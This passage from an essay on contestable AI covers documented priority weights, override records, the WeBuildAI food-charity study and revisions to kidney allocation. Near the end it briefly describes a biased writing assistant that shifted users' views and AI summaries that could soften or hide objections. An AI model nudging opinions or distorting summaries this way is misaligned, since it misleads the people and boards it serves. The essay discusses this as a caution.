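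Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of technology, took up Mouffe's idea as an ideal for engineers in her 2016 article "Can an Algorithm Be Agonistic?" It makes more sense to ask whether the arrangements around an algorithm are agonistic. In one sense the algorithm itself can't be, because the desk has to ring somebody first, and software that produced two incompatible orders would leave the choice to whoever picked up the phone. But the company can act on one ranking this morning and still let the people who lost the argument keep their alternative in working order, with a set date on which they can press for it again.

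Agonism, which keeps priorities open to dispute, suits trade-offs between worthwhile aims, such as revenue and care. It is a poor guide to values that an organisation has good reason to fix. For example, a bank's foreign-born customers should not have to win the argument against discrimination again every year.

### Priorities with an owner and an expiry date

*Contestable Camera Cars* describes a framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues for designing AI that people can contest, with five features for systems and six practices for developers. The features are safeguards that limit what a system can do by itself, controls for overriding it, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the whole system. The practices include deciding before development what people will be able to contest, debating the design openly, and oversight by third parties. Overrides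 and reviews mainly help people who dispute a single decision, while debate about the design and outside scrutiny can reach rules and aims. But nobody had validated the framework when that paper was written, and Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, say that researchers have evaluated little of the knowledge about contestable AI with practitioners.

The simplest measure is to write the priorities down and keep every version. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose living documents that track changes to what a system optimises for and to the assumptions behind it, and use Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 as an example. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a Reward Report has six sections. One covers how the designers measure performance and how the system might fail, and another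 covers which outside parties the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them. An earlier proposal, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), recommends that designers write the report before deployment, so that the people concerned can discuss the objective while it is still easy to change.

An entry for the complaints desk might list the new weights as 0.40 for revenue, 0.30 for urgency and 0.30 for vulnerability, with the head of customer service as their owner. It might also record that she changed them because three customers with failing phone lines had waited over a week, and that the sales team objected because two corporate clients might leave. The objection is worth including so that next year's reviewer knows what to check. An entry for an AI agent would also need to include the exact instructions and model version.

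In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) proposes making such statements of priorities public and machine-readable. In his example, a police department declares a weight of 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions, and can test rival systems against this declared strategy before buying one. The testing matters as much as the declaration because a system may not follow its owner's stated priorities.

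Each entry could also have an expiry date, on which its owner has to defend the priority again or let it lapse. If the old weights stay in force when the owner does nothing, people will soon ignore the date, whereas somebody will attend the review if the desk would otherwise go back to answering complaints in order of arrival. But a protection for pensioners should not disappear because a manager forgot about it, so the fallback needs to be safe for the people with the least influence.

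*Value-Centric AI*, an August 2026 editorial by Richter, Pfeiffer and colleagues, sets out six steps that cover many of the same points. The last column applies them to the complaints desk.

| Step | What it involves | At the complaints desk |
|---|---|---|
| Values articulation and trade-off authority | State which values are non-negotiable and who may settle trade-offs | The head of customer service sets the weights, but may not set vulnerability to zero |
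| Directional alignment and information integrity | Check that the system pursues the organisation's goals, and record how it reached its outputs | Every ranking carries the version of the weights behind it |
| Role and boundary design | Decide whether AI advises, assists or decides, and who can override, stop or contest it | Staff can move a case up the queue |
| Futures-oriented design | Rehearse conflicts between values before the system becomes hard to change | Staff act out a week in which thousands of phone lines fail |
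| Digital sovereignty and accountability architecture | Keep control of data, models and vendors, including a way out | Another vendor's software can read the case records |
| Feedback monitoring and continuous adaptation | Provide channels for challenge, watch for long-term effects and hold regular reviews | The weights come up for review every year |

Naming who may settle trade-offs is probably the most useful of these steps, because staff otherwise take their objections to people who can't resolve them. Richter and colleagues add that a warning has to reach someone who can intervene even when doing so conflicts with delivery targets. That would rule out the desk's manager if her bonus depends on clearing the queue. However, the steps don't specify who should have this authority, and the editorial argues for them from examples and earlier research without testing them.

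Richter and colleagues also warn of "capability erosion", in which people who routinely rely on AI stop practising the judgement they need to challenge it. This could defeat every other measure, because a clerk who has never put a queue in order herself will struggle to say what is wrong with the software's order. The desk could guard against this by having staff rank a few cases each week before they see the software's ranking.

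### Showing what the alternatives would do

Staff often express disagreement by overriding the software, and a record of overrides can show how far their priorities differ from the official ones. Suppose a clerk moves the pensioner ahead of the corporate customer. With the weight on urgency fixed at 0.3, her order makes sense only if the weight on revenue is below about 0.43. She then checks two equally urgent cases and keeps the software's order, which puts a customer rated 0.8 for revenue and 0.2 for vulnerability ahead of one rated 0.3 and 0.7. That order makes sense only if revenue has more weight than vulnerability, so its weight must be above 0.35. The clerk is therefore acting as if the weight on revenue were between 0.35 and 0.43, while the software uses 0.5.

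A few dozen such choices would narrow the range. If two clerks' ranges don't overlap, they probably disagree with each other or are considering something the formula omits, and either would be worth a meeting. However, the record misses the views of clerks who are too busy or too nervous to override the software, and an unchanged order may mean only that nobody looked at it.

Reviewers can also run last month's complaints through rival sets of weights and compare the results. It is easier to have a useful discussion about the 40 customers who would have received a same-day call under one set of weights but not the other than about whether vulnerability deserves 0.2 or 0.4. But whoever chooses the alternatives has a lot of influence. If the options for the revenue weight are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, 0.50 looks moderate. Each team should therefore supply its own version, and the customer care team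 should be free to propose a different sort of rule, such as taking vulnerable customers first whatever the revenue at stake.

Mayer goes further and would let people choose different priorities for the AI they use. Communities would write "value profiles", and each user would decide which ones apply in which situation, within fixed limits based on human rights and law. One profile might forbid an AI system that designs websites from making a subscription harder to cancel than to start. A group that disagrees with its community's profile could "fork" it, meaning copy it and change the copy.

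Forking could work well for a news feed, because one person's filter need not affect another's. It can't settle which customer the complaints desk calls first, because there is only one queue. Inside a company, forking seems most useful for rehearsal, with the customer care team trying its own weights on old cases. Mayer's proposal is conceptual, and he lists serious risks, including groups that become entrenched in their views, communities that dominate because they have more money, and users who can't keep up with all their profiles.

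### How a food charity built its own algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the year that researchers spent helping staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors to build one.

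Twenty-three participants each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, size, time since their last donation and other features. From these choices, software learned a model of how much weight each person gave each feature. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, see where the rules and the learned model gave different results, and choose the one that better represented their beliefs. Of the 15 who completed all the individual sessions, ten chose the learned model.

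The resulting models vote on every donation. Each ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule, a standard voting method, combines the rankings. With *m* options, a model gives *m* − *k* points to the option it ranks in position *k*. Suppose one model ranks four pantries A, C, D, B and another ranks them B, C, D, A. Pantries A and B get 3 points each, D gets 2 and C gets 4, so C wins although neither model put it first. This is often a sensible compromise, but a dispatcher who sees only the winner won't know that anyone disagreed. The charity's screen therefore showed how each group had ranked each option on average. The top twelve often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those as well.

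All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, mainly because staff knew the whole operation, and gave recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. If each group voted as a block between two options, the staff would lose only when all three other groups opposed them. Each of the three employees had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for each person from a recipient organisation.

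*WeBuildAI* reports a test of the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations from 2018:

| Measure | Dispatchers' real choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is perfect equality, 100 is maximum inequality) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
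| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread food more evenly than human dispatchers did and sent more of it to poor areas, without lengthening the drives. But the simulation included only some of the dispatchers' practical limits, and the dispatchers were busy people who tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. An algorithm that engineers wrote quickly without the participants might have done just as well. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower inequality score of 32. The figures are therefore good evidence for using an algorithm, but they don't show that having the participants build it helped.

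The better evidence for participation is what people learned about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave equal weight to recipients' needs. One employee realised that she had probably been hearing mainly from people with complaints. Staff also found that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour mid-sized or larger organisations. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, though she still considered the algorithm fair. Her loss of trust may be a sign that the exercise worked, since it revealed a disagreement the charity could now discuss.

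How people were asked also affected their answers. One employee gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but focused on travel time when she compared pairs. She chose the model based on pairs because it was closer to how she worked in practice. Another person might reasonably have chosen the rules as a statement of what the charity ought to do.

The study did not test whether the charity could reopen its priorities later. The models reflect what 23 people thought at the time, and if nobody retrains them, they could fix those priorities in place, which the project was meant to avoid. Mayer similarly argues that such projects are excellent for setting rules at the start but give people no way to switch between sets of rules afterwards.

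More recently, the same charity has started using a language model tool that sorts volunteers' feedback, suggests which donors and recipients to follow up with, and updates the directions that volunteers receive (*RescueLens*, 2025). In a test, the tool found 96% of the issues that volunteers had raised, and 71% of the comments it flagged were real issues. It also lets organisers concentrate on the 0.5% of donors who account for more than 30% of the problems. This helps the charity learn about practical problems such as locked doors and missing boxes, but following up with a donor would not answer a volunteer who thinks that the charity should drive further to reach poorer districts.

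### A decade of argument about kidneys

The American rules for sharing out donated kidneys are a longer test of public revision, though they use a published formula rather than machine learning. David Robinson's 2022 book *Voices in the Code* describes their history. The old rules relied heavily on how long a patient had waited. In 2007, at a public meeting in Dallas, the national transplant network discussed ranking patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. This would have produced more years of life from the same kidneys, which looks like a technical improvement, but it would also have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones, and critics called this unfair. The network eventually dropped the idea.

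The system that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The 20% of adult patients likely to live longest with a transplant get priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest. Waiting time still counts heavily for most other patients, and the network now counts it from the start of dialysis, even if a patient joined the list later. This helps people whose doctors were slow to refer them.

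The network has kept revising the rules. In 2021 it replaced the old local boundaries with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. In 2022 it banned a way of estimating kidney function that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. From January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time that affected patients had lost.

This is stronger evidence than the food charity's experiment, because people challenged the aim of a working system and the aim changed. Robinson highlights public participation, forecasts of who would gain and lose, and later audits. Forecasts seem especially important, because patients can't object to a formula unless somebody tells them how it will affect people like them. But the network makes its rules in public, with expert committees and detailed national data, which few employers do. The argument was also only about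 how to rank patients on the waiting list, so it could do little for people who never got onto the list.

### Slow, powerless or captured

The kidney revision took about ten years, and hospitals kept using rules that many people thought were unfair during that time. The food charity's participants each attended four or five individual sessions to design one algorithm. A company with 40 AI systems can't put that much time into each of them. Dobbe and colleagues suggest settling in advance only the disagreements that would stop a system from working, and leaving the rest for the people involved to judge as they arise. It also seems sensible to spend the most time on systems where the people who lose out can't go elsewhere. A version history and a named owner cost little, so expense is a weak reason to omit them.

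Another objection is that organisations consult people without giving them any power. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collected 131 projects that documented some way for people to influence an AI system. People helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in evaluation in 57, but they helped develop the model in only nine. Only three projects counted as co-governance. The collection is not a representative sample, and it concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects rather than ordinary workplaces. Still, a say in defining the problem may not be enough. CarCorp's definition of a good lead kept changing during the project, and participants who attended only the first workshop would have missed those changes.

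*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue". A manager can check whether a consultation is worth holding by first writing down what feedback would make her change the system. If she can't think of any, she shouldn't hold the consultation.

Even a consultation with real power can favour the people who speak up most. Lee and colleagues recruited willing donors, recipients and volunteers by email, and nearly all the participants were white. They left out the people who eat the food, partly because these clients knew little about how the service worked and partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. Participants compared pairs privately, which gave confident speakers less of an advantage than a meeting would have, but this could not help anyone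 who was absent. Expiry dates carry a similar risk, so the pensioner needs someone whose job is to attend each review on her behalf.

### Vendors, and AI that organises the debate

A company that rents a language model has no control over how the vendor trains it. Richter and colleagues argue that organisations can't sustain their values if they lack the authority to revise, contest or leave their arrangements with vendors. The retailer could keep its 1,000 old refund claims and test each new version of the model on them before switching. It could also negotiate for advance notice of changes and a few months' access to the old version. But the right to leave is less useful if other vendors' models have the same tendencies, and the retailer can find that out only by testing them too.

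Finally, an organisation might use AI to manage the debate about its AI. A board with 10,000 comments on a refund policy would want a language model to group the objections and draft a summary. Experiments with writing assistants give some reason for caution, since people's views moved towards those of a biased assistant even when they accepted none of its suggestions. A summary could also hide customers' anger from the board by turning "you are punishing people for being ill" into "some customers would welcome greater flexibility".

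Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as purposeful feedback that lies outside the range of previous input and challenges the basis of a consensus. A tool that sorts comments into categories based on earlier comments is likely to be worst at recognising this kind of feedback. It might find 96% of complaints and still miss the only one that questioned the policy's aim.

Some precautions take little effort. People can write down their views before they see any summary, and those who objected can correct the summary of what they said. The board can also read a random sample of the original comments, including some that the tool left out. To test whether this is enough, researchers could give one group of managers the original comments and another the AI summary of them, then compare whether each group reconsiders the policy's aim or only adjusts the 30 days.
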